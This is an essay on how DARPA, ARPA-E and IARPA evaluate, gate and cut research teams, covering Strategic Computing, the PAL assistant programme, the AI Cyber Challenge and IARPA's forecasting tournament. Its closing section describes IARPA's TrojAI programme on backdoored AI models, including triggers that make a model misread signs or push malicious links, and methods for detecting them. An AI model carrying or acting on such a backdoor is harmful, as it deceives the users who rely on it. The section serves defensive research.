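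The objection also conflates Heilmeier's question about exams with his question about who cares. McCarthy could have set a hard exam in formal reasoning, such as getting a computer to check a proof of a certain difficulty by a certain date, but passing it would not have satisfied a director who wanted a military customer. A funder more patient about applications could keep the exam and be much less strict about needing a customer.

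### After the launch

DARPA and ARPA-H present the questions as a way to assess proposed research, and The Learning Agency's *Does The Heilmeier Catechism Need A 2.0?* says that Heilmeier wrote them to help officials evaluate and select programmes. When an interviewer asked how many projects had survived the questions, Heilmeier could not remember, and said it would be better to ask how many had changed. The National Academy of Engineering says he kept using them as a management tool in later jobs, which may have included checking on work already under way.

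ARPA did put similar questions to running projects in October 1975, when Russell asked Stanford for a jargon-free summary of the year's accomplishments and why each one mattered. One group leader had spent the time on foundations for a new system and on writing proposals, and had nothing significant to report. Another group's draft emphasised possible uses in remotely piloted aircraft, but the colleague collecting the drafts doubted that the connection was close enough to mention.

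## Strategic Computing and the cuts of 1987

In 1983 DARPA returned to AI with a much larger programme, the Strategic Computing Initiative. Its aim was to build machines that could see, understand speech and reason, and to put them to military use within about ten years. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, put the total cost at just over $1bn by 1993. DARPA commissioned their history, but never gave them full access to its records and withdrew its support before they had finished.

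### The pyramid and the timetable

Robert Kahn, the head of DARPA's computing office, proposed the programme and pictured it as a pyramid. Better microchips at the bottom would allow faster computers, the computers would run better AI software, and the software would lead to new military machines. Kahn thought research was too unpredictable to say in advance what those machines would be. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, had to sell the programme to Congress and the armed forces, and insisted on named applications with dated milestones. The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* attributes much of Cooper's success in Washington to this. Japan's announcement of a national programme to build AI computers and President Reagan's increases in defence spending also helped.

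The October 1983 plan had an application for each service. The army would get the Autonomous Land Vehicle, which would find its own way along roads and across country. The air force would get the Pilot's Associate, which would warn a fighter pilot of threats and faults and help revise the mission in flight. The navy would get battle management software to help commanders keep track of their ships and plan operations.

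Cooper expected these applications to drive the research, because a contractor building a robot vehicle would need better vision software by a set date. But DARPA started the applications and the basic research at the same time, so the contractors had to begin with technology they could already buy. Roland and Shiman think Kahn's pyramid and Cooper's timetable were incompatible. The published plan included both, and the two men never settled which should come first.

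### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

Clinton Kelly, who ran the vehicle programme, asked vision researchers what milestones would be reasonable, decided that their answers were too cautious and added about 20%. They objected, and Kelly compromised on a schedule that they still thought was too hard. In August 1984 DARPA gave the aerospace company Martin Marietta a $10.6m contract to build the vehicle over 42 months, with an optional two-year second phase. Universities and other companies would supply the advanced vision software, but Carnegie Mellon didn't get its contract until January 1985, MIT until that August and three others until 1986. Meanwhile, DARPA added a demonstration for May 1985, six months before the first one it had planned.

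Martin met the new date by buying most of the parts off the shelf. The vehicle was a large white box on eight wheels, about three metres high, with a video camera at the front. It had to follow a kilometre of fairly straight paved road, and the rules let it drive without using its vision for up to a quarter of the way. It covered 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, a slow walking pace, and used its vision for 870 of them. By November 1987 it could average 14 km/h and steer around plastic dustbins.

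The demonstrations went well, but following a road by sight was much harder than Martin or DARPA had expected. The vision system's performance changed from day to day with the light. It was disrupted by shadows, dirt on the tarmac and the low autumn sun reflecting off polished pebbles. Martin increasingly worked on whatever would get the vehicle through the next demonstration. One of its road-finding programs assumed that the ground was flat, which made it quick to run but inaccurate on hills. A subcontractor could not test its obstacle-avoidance program in a car park because the program worked only on roads.

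The schedule also kept university researchers away from the vehicle. DARPA had wanted them to use it to test risky new software, but Martin ran more than 400 tests in the two months before one demonstration. Martin also had good reason to avoid software that might fail in front of the press. Carnegie Mellon therefore used DARPA money to build its own vehicle, NavLab, a converted Chevrolet van that moved at ten centimetres a second in early tests. Its builders had no public demonstrations to prepare for, so they could try things that might not work.

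On 6 November 1987, the day after Martin's most successful demonstration, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers reviewed the programme. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon called it "too much demo-driven" and complained that Martin spent much of its effort looking for existing techniques to use. Kanade was hardly neutral, since his university was developing NavLab, but Martin's choice of software supports his complaint. DARPA dropped the milestones and offered the vehicle to researchers as a shared test bed, which would cost $3m to $4m a year, but few of them wanted it. The army had never shown much interest either, and one officer pointed out that a huge, slow, white vehicle would make an easy target. DARPA cancelled the programme in April 1988.

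The naval battle management project had a much better relationship with its users. The navy installed prototypes in a room near the Pacific Fleet's operational headquarters at Pearl Harbor and fed them the same data the staff received. Officers tried each version and told the developers what to change. By 1987 the software could do in ninety minutes some work that took the staff about fifteen hours. Its task was probably easier than computer vision, so the comparison isn't entirely fair to Martin. Still, it suggests that an application can usefully guide research when its eventual users test it every week, and that public demonstrations twice a year are no substitute for that testing.

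### What Schwartz cut

In late 1985 Congress reduced military research spending, and that December President Reagan signed a law to shrink the federal deficit, which forced further reductions. Within months, the computing office's budget for Strategic Computing fell from $123.5m to $83.4m. These were the programme's first big cuts, and they had little to do with AI. Work on parallel computers, which split a task among many processors, was cut most, from nearly $40m to less than $25m. AI was cut much less, from $21.5m to $19.8m.

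The cuts reached AI after Jack Schwartz, a computer scientist from New York University, took over the office in the autumn of 1987. As director, he supervised several programme managers and controlled their budgets. Under him, combined spending on AI and robotics fell by about a third, from $47m in 1987 to less than $31m in 1989. Spending on expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules, fell from $5.2m in 1988 to $3m in 1990.

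Strategic Computing had paid two young companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to develop general-purpose tools for building expert systems. Schwartz told both that funding for these tools would end with their current contracts. On one trip to the west coast, he sat at one end of a hotel dining hall while each project's head stood at the other, with fifteen minutes or less to justify the funding. "It was Kafkaesque," said Richard Fikes, who led IntelliCorp's project. Edward Feigenbaum, a founder of both companies, thought Schwartz treated him fairly.

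Schwartz had argued in an encyclopedia article on the limits of AI that the field had found no unifying principles, and that expert systems relied on clever programming for one narrow subject at a time. If so, a general-purpose tool was a poor investment. He believed that AI was possible in theory, but that computers were still too slow, existing methods broke down on larger problems, and more money would not supply the missing ideas. He wanted DARPA to behave like a surfer waiting for a good wave instead of a swimmer struggling against the current. In 1987 he thought that wave was parallel computing, and he moved money into it.

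Schwartz was probably right about the general-purpose tools. Frederick Hayes-Roth, who had led Teknowledge's project, wrote in 1993 that the technology of the time had "no hope of producing a robust and general human-like intelligence". Schwartz's other judgements are harder to understand. He told Carnegie Mellon's researchers that he saw no new ideas in three years of work on speech, language and navigation, yet he increased the budgets for speech recognition and NavLab. Roland and Shiman attribute the NavLab increase partly to Kanade's prestige. Schwartz also began funding research on neural networks, which the original programme had discounted and a later version of NavLab used.

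A newer battle-planning project also survived because the army was enthusiastic about it and was already preparing to take it over. Robert Simpson, one of the AI programme managers, listed more than eighty AI systems that were in use or in prototype. Schwartz was unmoved, but Craig Fields, who had earlier pressed him to cut more, restored much of the basic AI budget for 1991.

These decisions had little to do with end dates. The initiative's plan extended to 1993, and the land vehicle's second phase, begun in March 1988, had almost two years left when DARPA cancelled it. The vehicle lost its milestones in the autumn that Schwartz arrived, and its funding a few days after Kelly left. An earlier plan to move university software into the applications had also ended after a departure. Ronald Ohlander, the AI programme manager who drew it up, retired in 1985, and his successors did not carry it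 through. Kahn and Cooper left that year too.

This supports DARPA's claim that new managers feel free to cut what they inherit. Managers and the agency's leaders can also cut work that is going well. In March 1988 a team led by Lockheed gave an impressive demonstration of the Pilot's Associate. Soon afterwards DARPA, which was under political pressure to produce usable prototypes, told the air force to stop experimenting and build a low-risk product for an existing aircraft. Carl Lizza, an air force scientist on the project, considered the result a failure, and no such system was in service by the end of the 1990s.

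Strategic Computing ended quietly. DARPA published no annual report on it after 1988, and Fields did not mention it by name at the budget hearings of March 1990. Much of its remaining work became part of a federal programme in high-performance computing.

### DARPA and the second AI winter

The late 1980s are often called the second AI winter, a term that conflates a commercial collapse with DARPA's cuts. The collapse had its own causes. Many AI researchers programmed in Lisp, and several companies sold expensive computers designed to run it. The market for these Lisp machines disappeared when cheaper general-purpose workstations from firms such as Sun Microsystems became powerful enough to do the same job. Expert systems could run on other computers, but many customers found them brittle because a small change in knowledge or working practice could make their rules obsolete. Start-ups also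 took longer to release products than their investors expected. Roland and Shiman treat this commercial trouble as one reason for Schwartz's cuts, so it can hardly have resulted from them.

DARPA did help create the earlier boom. The National Academies found that Strategic Computing drew much private investment into AI and that the Lisp-machine market was closely tied to it. DARPA also bought Lisp machines for its researchers just as the field was turning to workstations. Its contract terms made things worse for Teknowledge. General Motors, a major investor in the company, wanted its expert systems in C, a language widely used on ordinary computers, but DARPA's second contract did not cover the cost of translating Teknowledge's new tool from Lisp.

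Federal funding kept rising when the market collapsed. Including Strategic Computing, it went from $106m in 1984 to $257m in 1987 and $274m in 1988. DARPA's spending on basic AI research fell from $44m to $36m in 1988, but agencies outside the Defense Department increased theirs by $8.5m. A laboratory that relied on DARPA could therefore lose funding while federal support for the field held steady. The National Academies' figures stop in 1988, before the full effect of Schwartz's cuts, so research funding may have tightened further after that.

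### Why speech recognition lasted

DARPA resumed large-scale funding of speech recognition in 1984, eight years after the programme that produced Harpy had ended in an argument about its tests. This time, DARPA's managers and the researchers agreed in advance how they would measure results. DARPA and the National Bureau of Standards, now called NIST, held annual evaluations with carefully designed tasks and common test materials. Groups that were not DARPA contractors also took part, including AT&T, Cambridge University and LIMSI, a French laboratory.

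Martin's demonstrations could show that one vehicle worked on one road, but not whether another team's software would have done better. When teams are tested on the same recordings, one that gets 10% of the words wrong has a strong reason to copy the method of a rival that gets only 6% wrong. The National Academies say that successful techniques spread quickly to every participant and into products. A poor score also did less damage than a vehicle running off the road in front of reporters, because the teams were tested again the next year.

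The tests helped speech research survive the change of director. In November 1987 DARPA's leaders were asking the AI managers how to measure progress and tell success from failure. The speech researchers could point to their work on standard tests, which Schwartz valued. He could see whether error rates were falling without sharing his predecessors' faith in AI. Companies and foreign universities used the same tests, so the research no longer depended entirely on DARPA.

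Speech researchers also had the advantage of good results from hidden Markov models, the statistical approach that Harpy's builders had partly abandoned. In January 1986 Carnegie Mellon demonstrated a system that recognised 250 words of continuous speech from any speaker. By 1987 it could handle 1,000 words with 95% accuracy, although it took ten times as long to process speech as the speaker took to say it. By the end of Strategic Computing, researchers had reached the original goal of 10,000 words. Annual tests of computer vision, by contrast, might only have shown slow progress and given Schwartz another reason to cut it.

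The National Academies say the arrangement may have narrowed the range of methods researchers tried, and critics saw it as a sign that DARPA cared less about basic research. When everyone takes the same test each year, copying the current winner is usually safer than spending several years on a new approach that scores worse at first.

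## How DARPA tests and cuts research teams

A team that scored poorly in DARPA's annual speech tests could come back the next year. A phase gate is stricter, because a team that does badly may lose its funding. DARPA plans the gates before the research begins, so teams know when they will be tested and roughly what they must achieve.

### How a gate works

The manager first publishes a call for proposals that sets a target for each phase. A machine translation programme, for instance, might require software to translate 70% of sentences correctly after 18 months and 85% after three years. A team that bids accepts these targets, so one that thinks they are impossible can choose not to bid.

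DARPA often commits to paying for only the first phase of a contract and lists the later phases as priced options, which it can buy at an agreed price but does not have to. It can therefore drop a team by letting the contract run out. Cancelling mid-phase is messier because the government normally has to cover the contractor's winding-up costs. Agreeing the price early also protects DARPA if only one team is left, since that team could otherwise charge much more.

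Near the end of the phase, the team hands over its system and evaluators test it, ideally on material the team has never seen. The agency needs the results before the phase's money runs out, so an 18-month phase may leave only about 15 months for research. Academics often complain that these cycles are too short.

The manager then compares the score with the target and recommends what to do. This takes judgement, because a team may miss the target over a software bug it could fix in a week, or hit it with a method that cannot reach the next one. The agency can keep funding the team, drop it, redirect it or merge it with another. A redirected team might move from a failing translation method to collecting data that the other teams need. A merger can put a good component from a weak system into a stronger one, but it leaves the agency with one fewer independent attempt.

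### An invented example

Suppose, using invented figures, that each team an agency funds has a 20% chance of having the right approach to a problem. The first phase costs £1m per team and the second costs £6m. If the agency funds one team through both phases regardless of its first-phase results, it spends £7m and succeeds one time in five, so each success costs an average of £35m.

A perfect gate after the first phase is a test that every right approach passes and every wrong one fails. With this gate, the agency always spends the first £1m but spends the other £6m only one time in five. Its expected cost is £1m + 0.2 × £6m, or £2.2m, and each success costs an average of £11m. The chance of success is still 20%, because the gate can't turn a wrong approach into a right one.

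The agency needs more teams to raise that chance. If it starts four, and their chances are independent, the probability that all four are wrong is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41%, so the probability that at least one is right is 59%. The four first phases cost £4m. If the agency takes only one good team forward, it has a 59% chance of paying for a second phase, which adds about £3.5m to the expected cost, for a total of about £7.5m.

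| Plan | Expected cost | Chance of success | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team, no gate | £7m | 20% | £35m |
| One team, perfect gate | £2.2m | 20% | £11m |
| Four teams, no gate | £28m | 59% | £47m |
| Four teams, perfect gate, one goes on | £7.5m | 59% | £13m |

Cutting teams at the gate saves money, and starting with several teams raises the chance of success. The agency nearly triples that chance for about £0.5m more than the cost of backing a single team to the end. Each success costs slightly more with four teams than with one, because sometimes two or more teams pass and the agency uses only one of them. The agency also needs to have £10m available, because that is the cost whenever a team passes.

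In practice, managers sometimes keep or cut the wrong teams at a gate, and a test can't produce these savings if its results don't help them judge which approach is right. The four teams' chances of success also may not be independent. If the teams all come from the same small research community and share a mistaken assumption, they will probably all fail, and the agency will have paid for four teams with little more chance of success than one would have offered.

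### CALO and its yearly tests

In 2003 DARPA began the Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL) programme to build a software secretary that would improve by working with its user. DARPA described the programme in *Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL)* as the first broad research programme on such systems since Strategic Computing. It hoped that software assistants would eventually replace much of the large staff in a military command centre.

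DARPA funded two teams. SRI, which had worked on the speech programme of the 1970s, received $22m for the first phase of a five-year contract, and Carnegie Mellon received $7m for the first phase of its own (DARPA, 2003). SRI's system was called CALO, short for Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes, and Carnegie Mellon's was called RADAR. Carnegie Mellon was also one of 20 other institutions working under SRI's contract, so the two teams were only partly rivals.

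The programme manager, David Gunning, promised a working assistant from each team every year for five years, with a test each time. In *Beyond Science Fiction*, Gunning (2004) said the tests would measure how close the systems had come to reasoning and learning. According to Red Herring's *The invisible secretary* (2003), DARPA would not let CALO move to the next level if it failed its yearly test.

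After CALO had spent some time with a user, evaluators gave it a test of 153 questions, mostly about what it had learned about that user's working life. They compared its scores from year to year and tried to separate what it had learned for itself from what programmers had built in.

RADAR's test looked more like ordinary office work. *The RADAR Test Methodology* (Steinfeld, Bennett and colleagues, 2006) describes how each participant stood in for a conference planner who had just lost most of the rooms for a day and a half of a four-day event. The participant had two hours to sort out the schedule, rebook equipment and catering, correct the website and write a briefing for the conference chair. There were 107 emails to deal with, 42 of them irrelevant.

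Scores ran from 0 to 1, with two-thirds of the marks for the schedule. The 29 people who used ordinary office software averaged 0.507, the 34 who used RADAR with its learning switched off averaged 0.534, and the 32 who used it with learning switched on averaged 0.633. Learning therefore accounted for nearly four-fifths of RADAR's advantage over ordinary software. Including a version without learning was a clever way to test the programme's thesis, because a new office tool might have helped people simply by having better menus. In fact, participants found the ordinary software easier to use than either version of RADAR.

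The test showed that learning helped, but it was less useful for DARPA's decision about whether learning helped enough to justify another year's funding. Most of the hypotheses that Steinfeld and colleagues listed required only some improvement over ordinary software or over the previous year. One harder target, for the fourth year, required a person using RADAR to beat a person who had ordinary software and an assistant.

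The evaluators were not fully independent. Outsiders designed the scoring formula and the details of the crisis, but Carnegie Mellon's staff ran the sessions and scored the RADAR groups under the outsiders' supervision. The two sides also negotiated beforehand what kinds of crisis the test could include. The evaluators were not competing for the research money, but they answered to Gunning, who managed both the RADAR project and its external evaluation.

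Neil Yorke-Smith worked on CALO's calendar assistant, which learned when its user liked to hold meetings. Yorke-Smith (2018) later wrote, in *Evaluating a Knowledge-Based Scheduling Assistant*, that the evaluation had put too little weight on whether the software was useful or easy to use. The experiments simulated a period of real use in a controlled setting and mainly measured improvement from learning, so a calendar assistant could do well even if nobody wanted to keep using it.

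There is no sign that a failed test stopped either team. RADAR was still running in 2006, and CALO completed its five years in 2008. AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, described SRI as the prime contractor for both projects while Gunning was still in charge. DARPA may therefore have put RADAR under SRI's management, although the two projects had begun with separate awards.

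Congress had a clearer effect on the money, and the reductions for 2006 and 2007 did not depend on how well RADAR could rearrange a conference. The Senate wanted to take $55m from DARPA's cognitive computing research for the 2006 fiscal year, and the final budget left that research $35m below the previous year's level. The Computing Research Association (CRA), which lobbied against the cut, learned that the senators doubted the work's military value, according to CRA's *FY06 Appropriations* (2005). Congress took another $41.2m from the planned budget for 2007. In the same year, funding for the part that contained PAL fell from $49.5m to $33.0m, according to DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet* (2007).

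SRI's *Artificial intelligence* gives the programme's cost as $150m over five years and its size as more than 300 researchers from 22 institutions. Although the programme's tests had largely neglected usefulness, some of its results were put to use. SRI used some of the work to create Siri, which became a separate company in 2007 and later the voice assistant on Apple's phones. DARPA also arranged for the military to take up PAL's technology, and by 2010 the US Army was using some of it in a command system in Iraq.

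PAL also continued beyond its original contracts and five-year term. By August 2009 it had a new manager, Robert Kohout, and DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2010) still listed $26.3m for it in the 2010 fiscal year and a request for $16.3m in 2011. Some continued spending made sense while the army was adopting the technology.

DARPA would have found it hard to carry out its threat against CALO. Dropping SRI would have ended the work of some twenty institutions and most of the programme, leaving only RADAR, a smaller project at a single university, to replace it. DARPA could more easily press SRI to improve the weak parts of its system. A yearly test can help with that, but it saves the agency little money if there is no other team to fund.

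### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA had far more teams to choose from in the AI Cyber Challenge, which it ran with ARPA-H, the health research agency, from 2023 to 2025. Teams tried to build software that could find and fix security flaws in open-source programs without human help. Anyone can read and reuse the code of these programs, which are part of the systems that run hospitals, banks and power grids.

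This was a prize contest, so not every team needed a DARPA research contract before it could start. According to Trail of Bits (2025), a security company that took part, a system earned points for finding a flaw, proving that it was real and correctly repairing it, with more credit for speed and accuracy. Proof matters because a program that reports hundreds of imaginary flaws wastes the time of whoever has to check them. The rules prohibited human help while the systems ran.

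About 40 teams entered the semifinal, which ended in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. The seven highest-scoring teams advanced to the final and received $2m each, according to DARPA (2024). This cut was much sharper than any in PAL and came after only a year. DARPA also had no contracts to cancel with the losing teams.

The seven finalists had another year to improve their systems. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won the $4m first prize in August 2025. The security companies Trail of Bits and Theori won $3m and $1.5m respectively, and the other four finalists won nothing further. The two rounds paid out a total of $22.5m, and the organisers set aside another $1.4m for teams that could show their technology in use in critical infrastructure, as CyberScoop reported.

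In the final, the systems analysed 54 million lines of code and took an average of 45 minutes to produce a repair. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* put the total cost of computing and language models at $359,000, or about $152 per successful task, such as proving that a flaw existed or repairing it. The total excludes the cost of building the systems, which was surely much higher, but a company that runs a finished system on its own code doesn't have to pay that cost again.

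The organisers had planted flaws for the systems to find, but the systems also found real ones that nobody had known about. They repaired 11 of these in Java programs and none in C programs. A single ranking of the teams would not have shown this gap, which is significant because much essential software is written in C and its flaws are often dangerous.

DARPA's cut also did less damage to the losing finalists' work than ending a contract might have, because all seven finalists agreed to publish their systems for anyone to use. Cybersecurity Dive reported that four did so on the day of the results and that the others were due to follow within weeks. A company could take a good component even from the system that came seventh. In a conventional programme, DARPA might have had to merge two teams to get the same benefit.

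The contest suited this kind of research unusually well. Organisers can plant a flaw in a program and check whether a repair works, and they can give every team the same programs on the same day. Many of the entrants already had the skills and computers they needed. A prize would attract far fewer teams if entering required a new laboratory and three years of work.

The semifinal may also have removed some good ideas, because it selected the teams that were ahead after a year. A slower approach among the thirty or so losers might have overtaken them by the final, but DARPA had no easy way to find out because it did not enter the losers in the final. Most gates have this problem. An agency sees what happens to the teams it keeps, so it eventually discovers which of them were bad choices, but it rarely learns that a team it dropped was good.

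### How often managers intervene

The best evidence on how often managers change or end research comes from ARPA-E, the American energy agency, which gave researchers access to its internal project data. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, used those data to study what its managers did after awarding the money. Managers could abandon a project, shorten or extend its timeline, or reduce or increase its budget.

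ARPA-E changed projects frequently, especially their timelines. This fits with its review process, since staff review each project's milestones and work plan every quarter, according to ExecutiveGov. It ended projects early much less often, stopping about one in twenty by 2015. The final share may have been higher, because many of those projects were probably still running.

Poor performance predicted a change better than strong performance did. Managers seem to have used their discretion mainly to limit losses. An investor with the same options might have moved more money to the strong projects, though a research team that is already doing well can't always use extra money quickly.

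Goldstein and Kearney also found that projects which had lost time or money were less likely to have short-term research outputs than other projects that ended up about the same size. A project cut from $3m to $2m, for example, would be more fairly compared with one that finished at $2m without a cut than with one that kept its full $3m.

The result suggests that managers were fairly good at spotting weak projects, but the cuts themselves may have done some of the harm. A team that plans for three years and then loses the third may have spent the first two building equipment it never gets to use. The study can't fully separate these explanations, and short-term outputs are a limited measure for an agency that funds long shots. Goldstein and Kearney conclude that active management can make this kind of public research more productive if the funder also accepts a lot of risk at the start. In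 the invented example, too, an agency that can stop after £1m can afford to try ideas that will probably fail.

DARPA does not appear to have published comparable figures. In a later paper on how ARPA-E chooses its projects, Goldstein and Kearney wrote that too few empirical studies had examined how public research programmes are managed. ARPA-E's rate of one in twenty is a poor guide to DARPA's, partly because the two agencies may not be counting the same thing. When DARPA decides not to take up an option, the team's contract reaches its normal end, so a count of cancelled contracts would not include that team.

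## IARPA's forecasting tournament and its independent testers

IARPA, the research agency for the US intelligence services, pays one set of organisations to do the research and another to measure the results. It tries to avoid arrangements like DARPA's test of the office assistant RADAR, where staff from Carnegie Mellon, RADAR's developer, ran the sessions.

IARPA began operating in 2007 and took much of its model from DARPA, including short programmes and limited terms for managers. In 2017 its director, Jason Matheny, said the agency spent a quarter of its budget on test and evaluation (Government Executive, *Intel Community Scientist Subjects Contracts to Frequent Review*, 2017).

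### Who tests, and who pays

Researchers who score their own work can get flattering results without cheating, by picking examples that suit their method or by stopping experiments after a good run. A rival team would also make a poor tester, because it might want the other team to fail and would learn how that team's system worked. IARPA's conflict-of-interest policy covers both lost objectivity and unfair competitive advantage.

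The agency also excludes some organisations from the research competition. IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) Program* (2010), the call for proposals for a forecasting programme, barred other government agencies, federally funded research centres and university-affiliated research centres from bidding. Their special relationship with the government can give them access to its equipment or to confidential information. This access would give them an unfair advantage as competitors, but it doesn't prevent them from serving as testers. The testers in TrojAI, a later programme on AI security, were all organisations of this kind: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Sandia National Laboratories, Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

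IARPA appoints testers separately from the research teams and pays for testing out of its own budget, so a tester's income doesn't depend on which team wins. Testers still rely on IARPA for that income, and its programme managers write the test criteria. The separation protects a test from the researchers' influence, but not from the influence of a manager who wants the programme to look good.

Most of the research is unclassified, which lets more people compete. Matheny told Defense Daily that IARPA might ask for software to find videos of break dancing when it really wants software to find terrorist activity.

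### The tournament

The forecasting programme, ACE, began in 2010 with Matheny as its manager. Intelligence analysts often have too little data to build a statistical model of the events they have to forecast. Research had already shown that the average of many independent judgements usually beats a single expert. ACE was based on the idea that a weighted average could do even better if the weights reflected things like each person's past accuracy.

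IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation* lists five main contractors: Applied Research Associates, Draper Laboratory, George Mason University, Jacobs Strategic Solutions Group and the University of California, Berkeley. Berkeley's entry was the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who moved to the University of Pennsylvania.

Forecasting started in 2011. Each team recruited its own volunteers and chose how to train them, collect their judgements and combine the answers. The programme manager gave every team the same questions, about 100 a year, on subjects such as oil prices, clashes in the East China Sea and changes of leadership in Zimbabwe. Teams could suggest questions but did not choose the final list. Every day, each team sent its current probabilities to an independent evaluator.

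The government's test team also recruited a control group and used the unweighted average of that group's forecasts as the benchmark. Some years are easier to predict than others, so without the benchmark it would have been hard to tell whether a team had become better at forecasting or little had happened that year.

### How the scoring worked

The main measure was the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950. The score is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

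Suppose a team gives a ruling party a 70% chance of winning an election. If the party wins, the score is (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09. If it loses, the score is (0.7 − 0)², or 0.49. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Brier's original version adds the squared gaps for both outcomes, winning and losing, which doubles these figures.

Forecasters get the lowest, and therefore best, expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is 70%, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. Reporting 100% would give 0.30, and reporting 50% would give 0.25.

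The evaluator averaged the scores over the life of each question, so teams also gained by being right early. On a question that stays open for 100 days and ends in a yes, a team that moves from 50% to 90% after 60 days averages 0.154, while one that makes the same move after 20 days averages 0.058.

IARPA wanted teams to beat the control group by 20% in the first year, 35% in the second, 50% in the third and more than 50% in the fourth. If the control group scored 0.20, for example, a team would need to score 0.16 in the first year and 0.10 in the third. The contracts covered one year, with options for three more. IARPA warned that it would not keep teams offering "only minor enhancements to the current state of the art".

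### Why one team won

*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the Good Judgment Project beat the control group by 60% and the other teams by 40%. A US government case study, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, puts its lead over the benchmark at about 70%. The two accounts may use different years or comparison groups. By either account, the project passed IARPA's final target.

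IARPA dropped the other four teams after two years, though their results may not have been bad. If Tetlock and colleagues' two margins refer to the same questions, those teams were about a third better than the control group, which would comfortably meet the first-year target and fall just short of the second-year target. They probably lost their funding mainly because a rival was so far ahead, and a test with only one team could not have shown that gap.

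Forecasting took about an hour a week, and four of the five teams had trouble recruiting and keeping enough forecasters. Tetlock and colleagues attribute about 10% of their advantage over the other teams to recruiting and retaining better forecasters. Within their own project, training people to avoid common biases improved accuracy by about 10%, as did having them work in teams or prediction markets instead of alone.

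Better statistical methods helped most, improving on a plain average by 35%. The project gave more weight to people with good records, then pushed the combined forecast away from 50%. In the case study's example, an average of 70% moves up to 90%. This can make sense when forecasters know different things. If ten people each have a different reason to think an event is 70% likely, someone who knew all ten reasons might be much more confident than any of them.

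The project also put its most accurate 2% of forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into teams of their own. They beat IARPA's fourth-year targets in the second year, although some experts had put their earlier success down to luck and expected them to fall back towards the average.

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the winner of a forecasting tournament may not contribute the most to science. Researchers on other teams found a way to tell which members of a group were contributing and which were coasting. They also showed that it helps to correct individuals' overconfidence before combining their forecasts. Because these findings were published, IARPA could still use them after it dropped the teams.

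### Getting analysts to use it

IARPA planned to try the methods on working intelligence analysts in the fourth year. The test was needed because volunteers who forecast for fun may differ from people who have to do it at work. According to the case study, analysts often have little training in thinking numerically and may be reluctant to give forecasts that someone can score. A vague forecast, such as that a coup "might happen", is never clearly wrong. Letting forecasters stay anonymous made them more willing to risk being wrong.

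Adoption has been patchy. US intelligence agencies ran a classified prediction market for their own staff but closed it in 2020. The British government started an internal forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, that year. Tetlock, Mellers and some colleagues founded Good Judgment Inc., which sells superforecasters' predictions and training.

IARPA says that it "does not institutionalize programs", but it kept returning to forecasting. ACE led to ForeST, which used prediction markets to forecast developments in science and technology and aimed to involve more than 10,000 scientists and engineers. The Hybrid Forecasting Competition then combined human judgement with machine forecasts. Alongside it, IARPA ran a seven-month prize contest in which outsiders received a stream of forecasts from a crowd and tried to extract better ones. *IARPA Announces the Geopolitical Forecasting Challenge to Improve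 Crowdsourced Forecasts*, from IARPA's parent body, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), describes the contest.

So the line of research continued after ACE ended. This is weak evidence of lock-in, since ACE had met its targets and each successor addressed a new question.

### Looking for backdoors in AI models

TrojAI applied much the same design to AI. A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden behaviour that somebody plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. For example, an attacker might train a model to misread road signs only when they have a particular sticker on them.

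The programme started in 2020, and IARPA extended it in 2022 to cover more kinds of AI and to look for ways to remove backdoors. Four teams did the research. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, report that the testers built 19,264 models, from tiny networks to language models with 9 billion parameters, and that about half had backdoors. The testers trained another 28,235 models that were surplus or did not meet their standards.

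For most rounds, the testers divided the models into three sets. They published a training set so that anyone could develop a detector. They kept a test set secret, and teams could submit software to run against it roughly every 12 hours. NIST ran each submission on its own computers with no network connection, so that no human could step in to help. Because a team might still learn something about the secret models by submitting repeatedly and watching its score, the testers also kept a holdout set to see whether detectors did worse on models that their builders had received no scores for. In the image round where the testers checked this, the detectors did not do noticeably worse.

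The scoring caused more trouble than it had in ACE. At first, the main measure was cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. A detector that gives a clean model a 99.9% chance of having a backdoor gets three times the penalty of one that gives it a 90% chance, although both wrongly flag the model. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities to avoid these penalties, which did not help them find backdoors. The programme eventually switched to ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

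### What TrojAI found

Two detection methods did best. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's internal numbers without running the model. It is fast and worked well on small models, especially when researchers had similar models for comparison, but it worked less well on larger ones. Trigger inversion works backwards to reconstruct the trigger. It needs much more computing power but was arguably the more successful method, particularly in later rounds.

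Researchers at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts developed a variant for language models called BAIT, which searches for the attacker's intended output. If a backdoor makes a model tell users to click on a malicious link, the model tends to give the rest of that sentence an unusually high probability once it has the first word. BAIT tries many possible first words and looks for this pattern.

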